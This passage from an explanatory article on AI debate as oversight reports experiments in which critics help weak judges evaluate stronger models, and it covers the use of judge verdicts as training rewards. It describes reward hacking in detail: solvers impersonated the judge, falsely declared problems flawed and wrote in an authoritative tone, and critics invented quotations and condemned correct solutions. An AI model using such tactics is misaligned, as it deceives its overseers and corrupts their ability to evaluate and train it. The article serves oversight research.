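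The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from examples and produce a grid that exactly matches the hidden answer. The table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone and how debate compared with consultancy.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
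|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Code | +14.0 points | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Code | +1.4 points | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Code | −0.2 points | 38% | 43% |

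Only the first three gains in macro-F1 are statistically significant. In those pairings, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. The last two columns give false positives as an approximate share of wrong answers. The improvement looks larger on that scale, but the judges that benefited still accepted between about a fifth and a half of wrong answers after a debate.

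False negatives fell sharply when the proposer argued for its solution, but they differed little between consultancy and debate. When Opus 4.5 saw only the solution to a puzzle, 21.0% of its verdicts were false negatives and 16.0% were false positives. When a consultant defended the solution, the figures were 2.5% and 27.7%. The defence helped the judge recognise right solutions, but it also made wrong ones more convincing. In debate, with a critic present, false negatives were 0.8% and false positives fell back to 18.5%.

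Elasky and colleagues discuss two objections from a commenter in a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The first is that macro-F1 can favour whichever protocol makes the judge's verdicts more evenly split. The researchers responded by measuring balanced accuracy, which doesn't have this problem, and the three gains remained, at 13 to 14 points. The second is that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, so the experiment tests a well-organised grader rather than debate. The researchers accept that their debates are collaborative. Letting the critic agree makes the comparison with open consultancy fairer, but the experiment doesn't show how judges would cope with a critic that is trying to win.

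### When a critic helps

One might expect a critic to help whenever the stronger model is better at checking answers than at producing them. This was true in all five pairings. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. Yet debate helped in only three. Elasky and colleagues conclude that two other conditions have to hold:

1. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone.
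2. The judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The critic was slightly worse than the judge at classifying solutions in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing, so neither critic could help its judge much.

One of the programming problems illustrates the second condition. The task was to arrange *n* points in a tree so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a given number *s*, or to report that this is impossible. The proposer's program reported that it was impossible only when *s* was below *n* or above a maximum. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw the program alone, it worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the sum can never be less than 2*n* − 1. The judge then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, a case neither debater had tested. The smallest possible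 sum for three points is 3 + 1 + 1, or 5, so the program should have reported that this case was impossible. The judge rejected the solution.

In a similar case, a critic pointed out to the gpt-oss-20B judge that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, citing a special rule for zero that the program did not have.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of the sampled verdicts in consultancy but 31% in debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% in consultancy to 53% in debate. For the three judges that benefited from debate, the share in debate was at least 91%. No person checked Claude's labels, so the contrast between judges is more reliable than the exact figures.

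Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues stress that, with only five pairings, their explanation is a hypothesis. They later added three pairings on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings overall. The gpt-oss models gained nothing from debate on code but did gain on mathematics. But their judge scored 0.75 both after a debate and when it saw only the solution, so the critic had only undone the harm caused by the proposer's defence.

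It is also unclear whether the successful judges were really checking. Their macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, as it would if they had copied its verdicts. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics make mistakes on harder problems. Still, *When does debate help a weak judge* concedes that the judge is probably often "rubber stamping" the critic. Judges may write out a check and then reach the conclusion the critic suggested, in which case the verdict is only as trustworthy as the critic.

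The benefit of debate over consultancy also shrinks as the judge improves. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the model that was debating, the gain on code fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. When they kept the original judge but simplified its prompt, the gain fell to 7.3 points, which they consider the safer estimate. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own test cases, which sometimes led it to invent bugs in correct programs. Both changes raised scores in consultancy but hardly affected scores in debate.

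Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and this statement agreed with judges who also read the later speeches on 94% to 99% of verdicts. For the larger Qwen pairing, stopping after the first statement cut the cost per problem from about 6 cents to 2. Replacing the critic with a second independent consultant didn't produce a similar gain in either pairing tested.

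### Why false positives cost more in training

When a verdict serves as a reward, the AI tries many answers and training makes the rewarded kinds more likely. If the judge's errors were random, rejecting right answers would do as much harm as accepting wrong ones. The careful overseer from the opening section accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a right answer is 50 percentage points more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one. Raising either error rate by 10 points would reduce this gap to 40.

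But an overseer's errors usually follow a pattern, and the AI can learn it. Suppose the 40% of wrong answers that this overseer accepts are the ones written in an authoritative tone. An AI that always uses that tone when it is wrong gets more reward than an AI that is always right, because the overseer rejects 10% of right answers. As training makes the tone more common, the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts rises from 40% towards 100%. This is reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the judge to gain reward without doing the task well.

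False negatives are harder for the AI to exploit than false positives. If an overseer rejects half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, the AI earns a reward for half of its right answers and none of its wrong ones. It learns more slowly, but it still learns to give right answers, and it may learn to explain them in ways the overseer recognises.

False negatives can still harm training if they are common enough or systematic. An overseer who always rejects a sound method will teach the AI to avoid it. If the overseer rejects nearly everything, right and wrong answers earn almost the same reward, so the AI learns little.

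### Training with and without a critic

Testing how training changes the answers requires training a model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had trained debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, but they assigned each debater one of two fixed answers. A model trained this way can learn to argue better, but the training can't improve its answers because it doesn't write them.

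Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems in August 2026, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge itself never changed during training. They compared three sources of reward:

- **Judge alone:** the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Debate:** the same model, in a second role, first writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge votes eight times, and the solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour. The critic gets the rest.
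- **Answer key:** the model gets a reward when its final answer matches the key. This serves as an approximate upper limit.

The researchers used the key in the first two versions only to measure what was happening. They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

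TP and FP count the right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and right answers it rejects. For the careful overseer in the opening section, the formula gives (63 × 18 − 12 × 7)/√(75 × 70 × 30 × 25), or 0.53.

With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. It also declared problems flawed and wrote in an authoritative tone. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

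With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the impersonation didn't develop, although the model still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Peak accuracy on problems not used in training was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for the answer key. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%.

The two-point gain in accuracy is small, and the researchers put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so has no good way to know when to stop training. But the debate version also learned more slowly, because the researchers had cut its learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the delay in reward hacking could come from this slower learning rather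 than from the critic.

They also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. They hoped a right solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the model learned to hack this judge faster than the one that saw a single solution. The judge chose on grounds other than correctness, often because both solutions were right or both were wrong. If a model is right 70% of the time and its two attempts are independent, this happens in 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). Real attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the share is probably higher.

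### A weakened judge with one, two and three turns

In a further experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They then varied how much they gave it to read.

| Turns | What the judge reads | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One | Solution | The judge's reliability fell fastest |
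| Two | Solution and critique | Reliability held up better, but the critic often bluffed |
| Three | Solution, critique and the solver's rebuttal | Reliability and the solver's accuracy held up best |

With three turns, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and two turns. With the normal judge, a third turn did not help.

This seems to conflict with the finding that speeches after the first critique add nothing. A likely explanation is that Elasky and colleagues used critics that weren't trained to win. The trained critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, so the rebuttal had false claims to correct. The rebuttals had flaws too, including bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal.

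Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, that extra rounds help when a model starts to exploit its judge. They generated many candidate outputs and kept those the judge rated highest, instead of training the model. In their tests, optimising the critic as well as the proposer made no clear difference. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues concluded the opposite because, in their preliminary runs, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. Selecting from a model's existing outputs can't reveal tricks that it would discover only through training, so a fixed critic may look better in such tests than in a long training run.

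### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic in a debate also has a reason to hack the judge. In the August study, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received a higher reward when the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether "number" included complex numbers.

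The limit on the critique's length was essential. Without it, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same study, reports that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle flaw.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw a milder version. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more right answers, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising and exceeded the level reached by training without a critic. This fits the idea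 that an AI can learn even when many right answers are rejected, as long as right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones. The evidence comes from one illustrative set of runs, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training without a critic.

How much a dishonest critic matters depends on what the developer wants from the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would keep only the first answer once training ends, so they mostly don't mind if the critic lies, provided the answers improve. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. This is reasonable for training, but a developer who uses the debate itself to decide whether code is safe to run needs the verdict to be right. Training also carries a risk when the same model both answers and criticises, as in their study, because a model that learns to invent quotations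 as a critic will later be answering questions.

A better critic might not solve the problem, because a critic that can recognise the right verdict may still fail to convince the judge of it. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from.
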